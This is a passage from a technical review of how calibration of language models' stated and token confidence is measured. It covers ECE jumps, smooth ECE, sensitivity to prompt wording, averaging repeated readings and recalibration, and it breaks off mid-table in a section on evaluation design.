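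Other experiments also suggest that confidence responds too little to difficulty. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found a larger gap between confidence and accuracy on hard tasks than on standard ones for all 12 of their models. Claude's gap rose from −0.03 to 0.20, and Gemini's from 0.10 to 0.34. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), models recommended items from catalogs and stated their confidence. Mean confidence stayed between 67% and 86% in every condition and depended more on the model than on the catalog. Whether a model looked overconfident or underconfident on a catalog therefore depended mainly on its accuracy there. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and catalog, ECE equaled the gap between mean confidence and accuracy.

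### Jumps in ECE

ECE can also change abruptly when readings barely change. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two equally common items, one that the model always gets right and one that it always gets wrong. If the model gives both a confidence of 0.50, its ECE is zero. If its confidence rises to 0.51 for the right item and falls to 0.49 for the wrong one, the ECE jumps to 0.49, because ECE now compares 0.51 with an accuracy of 1 and 0.49 with an accuracy of 0.

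Binning doesn't reliably prevent this. With 10 equal-width bins, 0.49 and 0.51 are in different bins and the ECE is still 0.49. With 11 equal-width bins, both are in the middle bin and the ECE is zero.

The jump is so large because each reading moves toward its item's mark, which random measurement error does not cause. If independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 are added to a constant confidence of 0.50, the ECE in an unlimited sample is only about 0.008. Random movement across a bin edge can matter more in small samples. Suppose 100 answers all have a confidence near 0.90 and exactly 90 are right. If every reading is 0.91, the ECE is 0.01. If a random half of the readings are 0.89 instead, a ten-bin ECE rises to about 0.025 on average, because one half usually contains more right answers than the other by chance.

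Verbalized confidence is especially prone to this problem because models tend to give round numbers, which are often bin edges. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, 91.4% of the LifeEval readings from models without extended reasoning were multiples of 5%. Their paper's ECE formula puts a reading of exactly 0.90 in the bin below, while the calibration plots put it in the bin above.

Błasiok and colleagues propose starting instead from the distance from calibration, which is the smallest average change in confidence that would make a model perfectly calibrated. In the two-item example it is at most 0.01, since moving both readings back to 0.50 is enough. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) explains that this distance cannot jump, because an average change of ε in the readings changes it by at most ε. But *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration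 Distance* (2026) proves that computing it exactly is NP-hard in general, so evaluators need an approximation.

### What smoothing repairs

Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, replace the bins with a weighted average over nearby readings. For every point $t$ on the confidence scale, their method averages the differences between mark and confidence, giving more weight to readings close to $t$. It then adds up the absolute values over the whole scale:

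$$\mathrm{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} K_\sigma(t,c_i)\,(y_i-c_i)\right| dt$$

The weights $K_\sigma$ follow a normal curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, reflected at 0 and 1 so that no weight falls outside the scale. A larger $\sigma$ smooths more and never raises the score, so only one value of $\sigma$ equals the score it produces. The method finds this value, called the smooth ECE, by repeatedly halving the search range. The evaluator therefore doesn't have to choose a bin width or a level of smoothing.

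In the two-item example, with readings of 0.49 and 0.51, the smooth ECE is about 0.06 instead of 0.49, and it shrinks to zero as the two readings approach 0.50. Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that the smooth ECE is at least half the distance from calibration and at most twice the square root of that distance. In a demonstration, they moved the readings of right answers up and those of wrong answers down, by no more than 0.05. ECE with 20 bins rose from 0.06 to 0.31, while the smooth ECE stayed nearly constant.

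Smoothing does not remove regression to the mean, because it averages over different items with similar readings, whereas measurement error is a difference between repeated readings of the same item. In the running example, where the expected readings are calibrated, the smooth ECE of single readings is about 0.069, almost the same as the ordinary ECE of 0.072. In the underconfident case with a slope of 1.56, both scores are near zero, so neither can separate noise from bias.

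Like ordinary ECE, smooth ECE doesn't measure how well the readings separate right answers from wrong ones. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) found that smooth ECE plots made two recalibration methods hard to compare, because the plots don't show how much information each method preserves.

The jumps may not matter much in many ordinary evaluations. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) compared binned ECE with another smoothed version on image classifiers and found the two stayed close. But those classifiers give finely graded probabilities, unlike a language model that mostly states 90% or 95%.

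Researchers already use smoothed calibration plots for language models. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) draws them with a fixed $\sigma$ of 0.05 instead of choosing it from the data. The name "smooth ECE" is ambiguous, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out. Another measure with that name smooths the marks instead of the differences and uses a fixed width of 0.01, so a paper should specify which one it reports.

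Smoothing may be unnecessary when a model uses only a few confidence values. Błasiok and Nakkiran suggest giving each value its own bin then, which would suit a model that answers only in multiples of 5%. Rare values would still need enough items for a useful estimate of accuracy.

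## Whether the calibration score itself repeats across prompts

Repeating an evaluation under a new prompt gives a second confidence reading for each item and a second ECE. The two ECEs can agree even if many of the readings changed, and they can differ even if the items' ranking by confidence stayed exactly the same.

Suppose prompt A gives a confidence of 0.90 to 50 answers, of which 40 are right, and 0.60 to another 50, of which 30 are right. Here is how three other prompts could change the readings of the same 100 answers:

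| Prompt | Change from prompt A | Correlation with A | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | | 0.62 | 0.205 | 0.05 |
| B | 20 answers fall to 0.60 and 20 rise to 0.90, with 14 right in each group | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.205 | 0.05 |
| C | All readings rise by 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.213 | 0.10 |
| D | All readings fall by 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.203 | 0.05 |

Prompt B changes 40 readings by 0.30 each, but all three scores stay the same. A developer who shows only answers with confidence above 0.80 would show 50 answers under either prompt, but 20 of the 50 would differ between prompts.

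Prompt C keeps the order of the answers but doubles the ECE from 0.05 to 0.10. Prompt D shifts the readings by the same amount in the opposite direction, but the ECE stays at 0.05 because the shift halves the gap for the more confident answers and creates a gap of 0.05 for the others.

The Brier score reacts much less to such shifts. If a prompt adds $\delta$ to every reading, the score changes by

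$$2\delta(\bar c-\bar y)+\delta^2$$

where $\bar c$ is the original mean confidence and $\bar y$ the accuracy. When the two are equal, a shift of 0.05 adds only 0.0025. ECE can change by as much as the shift itself, and it does so if the model is overconfident at every level and the shift is upward. In the running example, where single readings are too high above 0.50 and too low below it, an upward shift of 0.05 would raise the ECE only from 0.072 to 0.083.

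### Prompt shifts in large evaluations

Adding items removes one source of variation in a summary score but not the other. If an evaluator measures the same $N$ answers under a newly drawn prompt each time, the variance of mean confidence is

$$\sigma^2_P+\frac{\sigma^2_{IP}+\sigma^2_R}{N}$$

With 1,000 answers and the running example's components, this variance is 0.0025 + 0.00002. The standard deviation is therefore about 0.05, and nearly all of it comes from shifts in the prompt averages. Repeated runs of one prompt would give a standard deviation of only 0.0035, so an evaluator who never changed the prompt would think the mean was almost exact.

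An average over a group is not necessarily more reliable than a single person's score. *Some Measurement Characteristics of Aggregated Versus Individual Scores* (Brennan, 1993) shows this using generalizability theory, with examples from course evaluations and performance tests. The same reasoning applies if we treat models as the groups and items as the people. Suppose the mean confidences of several models have a variance of 0.0010, and each prompt shifts each model independently with a variance of 0.0025. The reliability of a model's mean is then 0.0010/0.0035, or about 0.29, compared with 0.615 for single readings in the running example. The mean is less reliable, even though it has much less error than a single reading, because the models differ much less than the items do.

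### Token confidence in different contexts

Kim and Kang used a fixed-answer design to test whether a comparison between stated confidence and token confidence depends on the prompt. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered questions from four datasets, which gave 20 model-dataset combinations with 734 to 1,155 answers each. Kim and Kang kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they calculated token confidence.

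| Confidence | Mean ECE | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token, after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token, after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Token confidence has almost the same mean ECE in both contexts because large changes in opposite directions nearly cancel. In each combination, Kim and Kang subtracted the ECE of token confidence from that of verbalized confidence. Changing the context moved this difference by 0.287 on average, nearly as much as its average size after the bare question (0.304). The 95% interval for the change excluded zero in 19 of the 20 combinations. In eight of them, the kind of confidence with the lower ECE changed, and the intervals for both contexts supported the reversal.

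Accuracy largely determines which context gives the better ECE. Mean token confidence is 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the full prompt, so the bare question brings confidence closer to accuracy for a model that is right 30% of the time, and the full prompt does so for one that is right 65% of the time. The full prompt gave token confidence the better ECE in eight of the ten combinations with accuracy above 50% and in none with accuracy below 50%.

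The AUROC results show that the new context does more than stretch the confidence scale, which these ECE results alone could not rule out. Stretching the scale would keep every pair of a right and a wrong answer in the same order, so AUROC would not change. If a right answer moves from 0.20 to 0.80 and a wrong one from 0.10 to 0.60, the right answer still ranks first. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) gives a short proof that also covers ties. AUROC rose in all 20 combinations, and the average rise from 0.568 to 0.757 requires at least 19% of the pairs to change their order.

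A recalibration test supports this conclusion. Kim and Kang fitted isotonic regression, which finds the best rescaling that never reverses the order of two readings, separately in each context. If the contexts differed only in scale, the recalibrated Brier scores would match, but they were 0.196 after the bare question and 0.170 after the full prompt. Applying one context's rescaling to the other worsened the Brier score by 0.124 to 0.149 on average, so a developer who changes the prompt can't keep the old recalibration.

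Token confidence ranks answers better after the full confidence prompt than after the bare question, even when the answers came from a different prompt. Kim and Kang tested this with answers that the models had given to a simpler prompt, which requested a short guess without a probability. The AUROC for these answers was 0.573 after the bare question, 0.730 after the full confidence prompt and 0.775 after the simpler prompt, so most of the improvement did not depend on using the prompt that had produced the answers.

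The choice of ECE estimator mattered far less. Replacing ten-bin ECE with three alternatives, including a smoothed version, changed the difference between verbalized and token confidence by 0.005 to 0.027 on average when token confidence came from the bare question. The number of combinations that reversed stayed the same with anywhere from 5 to 50 bins.

But going from a bare question to a full confidence prompt is a much larger change than a paraphrase, so 0.287 does not estimate the effect of ordinary rewording. Most of the effect came from telling the model to give a short guess. The ECE difference changed by only 0.113 between a prompt with that instruction and the full confidence prompt, with no clear reversals. The effect was also smaller when the models chose a letter from a list of options, averaging 0.071 with one clear reversal in ten combinations. The effect did not shrink with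 model size. Four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, had average changes of 0.306 or more.

### Accuracy, missing readings and normalization

Most evaluators let the model answer again under each prompt, so the ECE can change for reasons other than noise in the confidence readings. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested this with small open models on five sets of classification and reasoning questions, using 500 questions for each combination of model, question set and prompt variant. Their main confidence results cover five models and five variants, including a paraphrase, a reordered prompt, a prompt with three worked examples and one with an instruction to reason step by step.

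Accuracy depended heavily on the prompt. On two short-text classification datasets, moving the instruction away from the text lowered accuracy in all ten combinations of model and dataset, by 0.061 to 0.471. If an overconfident model kept the same confidence while its accuracy fell by 0.30, its ECE would rise by 0.30 even with no measurement error.

Some prompts also yielded hardly any usable readings. The experimenters asked for a probability in the same words after every prompt variant. After the paraphrased question prompt, Mistral-7B gave a usable number for between 0.2% (1 of 500) and 42.4% of the questions in a set. After three other variants, it did so for at least 80% of the questions in 12 of 15 cases. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal helped, but the rate after the paraphrased prompt was still only 10% to 78%.

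Such failures can change the ECE even if every usable reading stays the same, since the remaining questions may be easier or harder than the full set. Karmakar and Chatterjee therefore left out combinations with fewer than 80% usable readings when they averaged the ECE of stated confidence. An average failure rate for each model would have hidden the problem because Mistral's failures were concentrated in one variant.

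For token confidence, the score also depended on whether the experimenters normalized the probabilities over the valid answer letters. A model choosing among options A to D might give B a probability of 0.30 and the four letters together 0.40, with the rest going to other words. The raw confidence in B is 0.30, but the normalized confidence is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. Researchers call the result ECE whichever number they use. Across the 125 combinations, switching between the two changed the ECE by 0.149 on average, and in the most extreme case it fell from 0.891 to 0.066.

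That average partly reflects an inconsistency in the original analysis, which used one rule to find the model's chosen letter and another to mark the answer. With a single rule for both, the average change was 0.114 and the median was 0.017, so most combinations barely changed, but 18.4% still changed by more than 0.20. In the original analysis, the change averaged 0.247 for the prompt with worked examples and 0.085 for the reordered prompt. An evaluator who compares raw token confidence across prompts could therefore mistake a difference in where the model puts its remaining probability for a change in calibration.

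### Steady scores in the *I-CALM* tests

In other experiments, the scores changed little. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, developed a prompt that encourages models to withhold doubtful answers. Since the method relies on stated confidence, they first checked whether rewording the prompt affects that confidence. GPT-4o mini answered 14,267 questions from PopQA at temperature 0 under four prompts with the same structure but different wording. The Brier score of its stated confidence stayed between about 0.33 and 0.35, and its ECE stayed a little under 0.40.

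The check does not measure whether prompts agree on individual items. Zong and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.54 between stated confidence and token confidence, but both were measured under the same prompt. If the errors in the two signals were independent, this would imply a reliability of at least 0.54², or 0.29, for runs of that prompt. Even this low minimum is doubtful, because both signals come from the same reply and could share errors. Agreement between prompts could be measured by correlating the readings from two prompt wordings on the same questions, as in *Look It Up*, or by calculating how far each reading moves, as Xia and colleagues did.

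Scores averaged over this many questions can stay steady even when individual readings vary a lot. A within-item standard deviation of 0.15, as in the running example, would move the mean confidence over 14,267 questions by only about 0.001. GPT-4o mini was right on about 38% of the questions, so an ECE near 0.38 mostly reflects the gap between its mean confidence and its accuracy. The Brier score would stay steady too, because noise of the same size would add the same amount under every prompt. The results are good evidence that these wordings did not shift the readings as a whole, but hardly any evidence about how steady the readings are for single items.

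Changing the response scale had little effect on the scores either. The ECE was 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1 and 0.41 on scales from 0 to 20 and from 0 to 100. Dai and Wang found that a 0–20 scale separates right from wrong answers better, which is consistent with this result because ECE doesn't measure that separation. The correlation with token confidence was 0.59 on the 0–20 scale and 0.55 on the 0–100 scale, so the readings of single items may have differed somewhat even though the ECE was the same.

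Zong and colleagues repeated the test with five wordings on nine subjects from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They asked each question ten times and used the median confidence, so single readings would probably vary more. In seven subjects, the ECE of stated confidence differed by at most 0.027 between wordings.

History was the clearest exception, with an ECE of 0.279 under one wording and 0.346 to 0.352 under the other four, while accuracy differed by only about 0.02. If the model was overconfident at every level, its mean confidence must have been about 0.05 lower under the first wording, like the uniform shift in the invented example. Token confidence was less steady in law, where its ECE ranged from 0.231 to 0.407.

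### When a ranking by ECE survives a new prompt

Models can keep the same ranking by ECE even if every ECE changes, most simply when the gaps between them are large compared with the changes. If a new prompt shifts each model's confidence readings uniformly by at most 0.05, each ECE changes by at most 0.05, apart from effects at bin edges, so two models whose ECEs differ by more than 0.10 stay in the same order.

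The MMLU-Pro results illustrate this with subjects instead of models. Across all the wordings, GPT-4o mini's ECE for stated confidence was 0.436 to 0.492 in engineering and law, 0.246 to 0.265 in computer science, and 0.097 to 0.139 in biology and economics. These ranges don't overlap, so the three groups stay in the same order whichever of the wordings are used, but the order within each pair of subjects depends on the wording.

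Comparisons between stated and token confidence on the same data were less consistent across wordings. In six subjects, the same kind of confidence had the lower ECE under all five wordings. In biology, history and physics, one wording reversed the result. The differences in biology and physics were never more than 0.03, so a reversal there is unsurprising. In history, however, the ECE of stated confidence was 0.175 lower than that of token confidence under one wording and 0.034 higher under another.

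A prompt that raises two models' confidence equally can also reverse their ECE ranking if one is overconfident and the other underconfident. Suppose one model is overconfident by 0.04 at every level and another is underconfident by 0.06, so the overconfident model has the better ECE. If a new prompt raises both models' confidence by 0.05, their ECEs become 0.09 and 0.01, and the ranking reverses. If both had been overconfident, the difference between their ECEs would have stayed the same. This helps explain the reversals that Kim and Kang found. Token confidence was mostly below accuracy after the bare question and above it after the full prompt, while stated confidence did not change.

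Models that are all strongly overconfident should therefore keep their order more often. Karmakar and Chatterjee measured how far mean stated confidence exceeded accuracy on MMLU-Pro, with two different requests:

| Model | Decimal from 0 to 1 | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.707 | 0.702 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.673 | 0.648 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.608 | 0.700 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.600 | 0.316 |

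Only Qwen and Phi change places, although Llama's excess falls by almost half. This fall may be partly due to missing readings, because Llama produced enough usable percentages for only one prompt variant, compared with three for decimals.

Recalibration methods applied to the same confidence readings can keep their ranking across prompts even when the difference between them is small. Afrin and Shihab had eight small models judge whether fixed answers were correct, using four prompts, three with different wordings and one that reversed the order of the reference and the answer. They then recalibrated the readings with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every reading by one fitted number. Under all four prompts, fitting this number on 16 marked answers from the same kind of task lowered the Brier score more than fitting it on another task. The advantage was only 0.013 to 0.026,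 which is less than either method's improvement varied between prompts. The ranking probably held because a prompt that changed the raw readings affected both methods. Using the same readings should also help keep rankings by ECE stable, as long as the methods all leave the readings above accuracy or all leave them below it.

Methods that use different readings have no such protection. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 open models whether one variable directly causes another, using five styles of prompt. Agreement between prompts or between models was better calibrated on average than stated or token confidence, but the advantage depended on the model and the prompt and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

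Some differences are too small to rank methods even under one prompt. Ghosh and colleagues predicted an order for three kinds of confidence before their experiment. On the full test data, the best and worst ECE differed by only 0.007 (95% interval −0.016 to 0.027). A shift of 0.01 in one kind of confidence could be enough to change that order.

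## What changes when repeated readings are averaged

When confidence readings are unstable, an evaluator can collect several for each answer and use their mean. The mean is less noisy than a single reading, but it is a different quantity and can be calibrated differently. In the eight-item model from the opening section, single readings had an ECE of zero, while the means of three runs had an ECE of 0.375.

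### Averages of calibrated forecasts

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved more generally, in *Combining probability forecasts*, that a weighted average of individually calibrated probability forecasts for the same event is never calibrated itself if at least two forecasts with positive weight sometimes differ. Hora found a similar result in 2004 for experts who give whole probability distributions, according to *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026).

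The proof for two equally weighted readings is short. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be readings of the same answer, $a$ their mean and $y$ the answer's mark. Because $c_1$ is calibrated, items with a given value of $c_1$ are right that fraction of the time, so $\mathbb{E}[c_1y]=\mathbb{E}[c_1^2]$. The same holds for $c_2$, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[a(y-a)] = \tfrac12\mathbb{E}[c_1^2]+\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[c_2^2]-\mathbb{E}[a^2] = \tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(c_1-c_2)^2\bigr]$$

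The left side would be zero if the mean were calibrated, but the right side is positive whenever the readings sometimes differ. The mean is then underconfident, meaning that accuracy tends to be above the mean reading when that reading is high and below it when it is low.

Calibrating single readings already accounts for their error. If answers with a single reading of 0.70 are right 70% of the time, that figure includes some answers that reached 0.70 only because error raised the reading. When five readings under different prompts average 0.70, most of the error has canceled out. The mean is therefore stronger evidence than any one reading, and answers with that mean are right more than 70% of the time.

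Machine learning researchers have found the same effect in ensembles, which average the probabilities of several separately trained neural networks. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) showed in theory and in experiments that averaging calibrated networks lowers confidence and leaves the ensemble miscalibrated. In *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of El Niño forecasts, the ensembles were fairly well calibrated, but their ECE was worse than that of almost all their members because the averaged probabilities were too low.

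### The running example under two assumptions

Suppose that single readings in the running example are calibrated. As the section on ECE explained, accuracy must then rise by 1/0.64, or 1.56, for each unit of expected reading. The mean over five prompts has an error variance of 0.0225/5 = 0.0045, so its total variance is 0.0445 and its reliability is 0.0400/0.0445 = 0.90. Its calibration slope is 1.56 × 0.90, or about 1.40, and

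$$\mathrm{ECE} = (1.40-1)\times\sqrt{0.0445}\times\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.068$$

An answer with a mean reading of 0.70 is right about 78% of the time.

If the expected readings are calibrated instead, averaging helps. The slope for the mean of five prompts is 0.90, compared with 0.64 for single readings, and the ECE falls from 0.072 to 0.017. For other numbers of prompts, with one run each, the results are:

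| Readings averaged | ECE if single readings are calibrated | ECE if expected readings are calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.072 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 0.068 | 0.017 |
| 10 | 0.079 | 0.009 |
| Unlimited | 0.090 | 0 |

The middle column is approximate, because a slope above 1 would give some answers an accuracy below 0 or above 1.

Averaging five readings instead of using one improves the Brier score by 0.018 in both cases. An evaluator who looked only at ECE in the first case would conclude that averaging had made the readings worse, although they had become more informative.

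### Averaged confidence in reasoning models

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested averaging on three open reasoning models and 17 sets of questions. They ran the same prompt up to ten times per question and drew between one and eight of these samples. They then took the most common answer and averaged the stated confidence of the samples that gave it. The AUROC of this average, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, was:

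| Subject | 1 sample | 2 samples | 5 samples | 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 71.3 | 73.4 | 79.7 | 81.4 |
| Other sciences | 73.8 | 75.8 | 77.9 | 78.3 |
| Humanities | 68.5 | 70.4 | 72.3 | 72.6 |

Changes in the most common answer as samples are added may also contribute to the changes in AUROC, alongside noise reduction. From one sample to eight, accuracy rose from 89.6% to 91.9% in mathematics and from 79.1% to 81.0% in the other sciences. The AUROC values for larger numbers of samples are therefore based on a partly different set of answers.

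The step from one sample to two is the cleanest comparison. Del and colleagues broke ties at random, so a vote between two answers can't improve accuracy. Accuracy stayed the same, but AUROC rose by about two points in each subject, which is good evidence that averaging itself helps.

This first step also gives a rough estimate of the effect of further averaging. If readings are roughly normal, averaging $k$ of them multiplies the distance between right and wrong answers, in standard deviations, by $\sqrt{k/(1+(k-1)\rho)}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between repeated readings among the right answers, and likewise among the wrong ones. With $\rho$ chosen to match the first step, eight samples should give an AUROC of about 75 in mathematics, 78 in the other sciences and 72 in the humanities. Noise reduction could explain nearly all of the gain outside mathematics, but less than half of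 it in mathematics.

The mathematics average also depends heavily on one of its three question sets, which has only 60 competition problems. AUROC on that set rose from 66.4 to 81.7. With eight samples, one of the models got 98.2% of these problems right, so its AUROC depended on where a single wrong answer ranked. Without this set, the average gain in mathematics is 7.5 points instead of 10.1.

Averaging only the readings for the most common answer also discards the information in the other answers. When Del and colleagues averaged the mean confidence with the share of samples that agreed, two samples gave an AUROC of 84.2 in mathematics, 80.2 in the other sciences and 74.9 in the humanities. All three are higher than for stated confidence with eight samples. Meyer and colleagues found no reliable benefit from a similar combination on their trivia questions, but each model made only eight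 or nine errors, so they could easily have missed a benefit.

### First and mean confidence in radiology cases

AUROC can't reveal whether the averages were calibrated. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, also measured ECE and the Brier score. Four models answered 94 multiple-choice cases 20 times each at temperature 1.0. The experimenters compared the confidence in the first answer with the mean confidence over all runs that gave the most common answer:

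| Model | Accuracy, first and most common answer | ECE, first and mean | Brier score, first and mean | AUROC, first and mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 48.9%, 55.3% | 0.340, 0.284 | 0.339, 0.317 | 0.706, 0.636 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.5%, 72.3% | 0.208, 0.216 | 0.229, 0.243 | 0.532, 0.661 |
| GPT-5 | 67.0%, 68.1% | 0.176, 0.172 | 0.230, 0.235 | 0.719, 0.659 |
| GPT-4o | 43.6%, 46.8% | 0.468, 0.436 | 0.459, 0.436 | 0.597, 0.592 |

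When repeated readings were averaged, the changes in ECE closely followed the changes in accuracy. Claude's accuracy rose by 0.064 and its ECE fell by 0.056. GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 0.032 and its ECE fell by the same amount. Gemini's accuracy fell slightly and its ECE rose slightly. In an overconfident model, changes in accuracy alone could produce this pattern, so these results are weak evidence that averaging the confidence readings improved calibration.

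The AUROC results are mixed. Han and colleagues suspect that chance made first readings look better for two of the models, and suggest that averaging may also reduce the differences between cases. Smaller differences alone wouldn't lower AUROC, which depends only on how the cases are ranked. The uncertainty is large because there are so few cases, with a 95% interval for Claude's AUROC of 0.602 to 0.810 for first readings and 0.523 to 0.748 for means. Scoring the same fixed answer with one reading and then with the mean of 20 would have separated the effect of averaging from the effect of the vote.

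### Errors that averaging leaves in place

Averaging cannot correct an error in the expected reading. If a model has learned something false, it may repeat the wrong answer with high confidence on every run. In the trivia experiment by Meyer and colleagues, all three additional samples supported the wrong answer for two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight errors. DeepSeek had the same problem. One of the repeated errors was about the origin of the ambulance. More samples from the same model would probably have made such answers look better supported.

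Averaging also doesn't remove a bias common to all prompts, so if the answers stay fixed, the ECE of the averages can't fall below the gap between mean confidence and accuracy.

Forecasts of real events, which have a fixed outcome, show how much error remains. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, compared single forecasts with averages on 1,614 questions from two forecasting platforms. They also recalibrated the single forecasts with isotonic regression, fitted to earlier questions:

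| Model | Forecasts averaged | ECE, single | ECE, average | ECE, single after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 0.104 | 0.100 | 0.038 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 0.119 | 0.099 | 0.043 |
| Qwen3 32B | 10 | 0.111 | 0.097 | 0.040 |
| Qwen3 8B | 10 | 0.164 | 0.148 | 0.054 |

The single forecasts were overconfident, and averaging removed only a small part of the error. Averaging made the forecasts more informative, for example raising Qwen3 32B's AUROC from 0.661 to 0.700. Recalibration left AUROC almost unchanged, so the two methods fix different problems. The comparison is imperfect because the single forecasts came from runs at temperature 0 and may differ from a typical random draw.

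Averaging repeated runs of a single prompt also leaves prompt effects in place. Suppose the expected readings in the running example are calibrated. Averaging five runs of one prompt lowers the ECE from 0.072 to 0.044, while averaging one run of each of five prompts lowers it to 0.017. Even unlimited runs of one prompt would leave the ECE at 0.036, because they don't average out the item-by-prompt interaction. If prompts also shift all readings up or down, with a standard deviation of 0.05 as in the full running example, repeating one prompt leaves that shift unchanged. Averaging over five prompts reduces its standard deviation to 0.022. The averages in the reasoning and radiology experiments each came from one repeated prompt, so they may contain both kinds of prompt error.

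### Recalibrating the average

A developer who will use averaged readings should average first and recalibrate afterwards. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, call this order "pool-then-calibrate". If each reading is recalibrated before averaging, the average is underconfident again, by Ranjan and Gneiting's result.

The running example shows the size of the mistake. If the expected readings are calibrated, single readings are too extreme, and the right correction multiplies their distance from 0.50 by 0.64. The mean of five prompts needs a much milder correction, with a factor of 0.90. For that mean, the results are:

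| Correction | Factor | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.017 | 0.2145 |
| Fitted to single readings | 0.64 | 0.044 | 0.2170 |
| Fitted to means of five readings | 0.90 | 0 | 0.2140 |

The correction for single readings leaves the averages worse calibrated than no correction would. Applying it before averaging gives the same result as applying it afterward, because multiplying every reading by 0.64 also multiplies their mean by 0.64. The correction for five-prompt means is also wrong for single readings, and would lower their ECE only from 0.072 to 0.052. The developer must therefore fit the calibrator to averages of the same number of readings that will be used in practice, with the same mix of prompts and runs.

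Even the direction of the correction can vary. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system based on language models. On one set of questions, averaging ten forecasts lowered the system's Brier score from 0.1182 to 0.1140. Multiplying the log-odds of each average by √3, which turns 0.70 into 0.81, lowered the score further to 0.1076. The averages were evidently too cautious, as the theorem predicts when single forecasts are calibrated, but the single forecasts may already have been too cautious.

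The same kind of adjustment can fail elsewhere. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested a forecaster based on GPT-5.1. Averaging ten runs improved its Brier score by 6.6%, but Platt scaling with a fixed factor, which adjusts the log-odds, made the score 1.7% worse than the original forecasts' score. A developer should therefore estimate the correction from marked answers instead of assuming that averages always need stretching.

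Ranjan and Gneiting proposed a correction that passes the average through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution. Its two fitted parameters let the curve stretch or compress the readings. Isotonic regression is more flexible but usually needs more marked answers.

A fitted correction can also fail on new kinds of questions. When Dai and colleagues applied their calibrators to questions from a third platform, isotonic regression raised Qwen3 32B's ECE from 0.097 to 0.141. The marked answers used for fitting should therefore come from questions like those the developer expects. The evaluator should also keep these answers separate from the ones used to score the result.

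Averaging only the readings for the most common answer also makes the number of readings vary between questions. If all eight samples agree on one question and only four agree on another, the first mean contains eight readings and the second contains four. The errors in the two means have different variances, so the same correction may not suit both. With enough data, a developer could fit a separate correction for each number of readings. It is simpler to choose the answer first and then collect the same number of confidence readings for every answer.

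## Designing and reporting an evaluation that measures both

Single readings and averaged readings need different calibration scores and different corrections, so an evaluator should decide how people will use the confidence before collecting any data. The whole evaluation can follow this order:

1. State what the confidence describes, either one response or the model's expected accuracy on a question, and what people will do with it.
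2. Collect the answers, store their exact text and mark them without looking at the confidence.
3. Write a set of equivalent prompts and have people check them.
4. Run a pilot in which a random subset of items gets at least two runs of every prompt.
5. Estimate the variance components from the pilot.
6. Choose the number of prompts and runs for the full evaluation.
7. Compute the calibration scores for the reading that people will use and again for the average.
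8. Attach intervals by resampling whole items.

The exact wording of an answer can affect a model's confidence in it. Kim and Kang gave models two accepted forms of the same correct TriviaQA answer, and confidence was 0.114 higher for the dataset's standard form than for the first alternative it listed. To measure confidence in a fixed answer, they placed the answer in the model's reply and let the model write only the probability. Doing this with the model's own answer changed its confidence by at most 0.022 for any model and dataset. If a service doesn't allow this, the evaluator can ask in a separate call, but should then collect every reading that way, since Meyer and colleagues got much lower confidence from DeepSeek in a separate call.

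Kishore recommends using six to ten prompt paraphrases and having two experts confirm that they are equivalent. One faulty prompt can badly distort the results. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, differences between four prompts explained 2.7% of the variance in the average score. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so the length limit cut off many responses. Including that prompt and marking the cut-off responses wrong would have raised the share to 70%.

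The pilot should use the temperature users will have. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) warns against lowering it to reduce noise. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true/false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4.

### A budget of 5,000 readings

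Suppose an evaluator has 500 items and can afford ten readings of each. With the running example's variance components, the options include:

| Design | Relative reliability of the average | SD of mean confidence if the prompts are redrawn | Separates run noise from item-by-prompt interaction |
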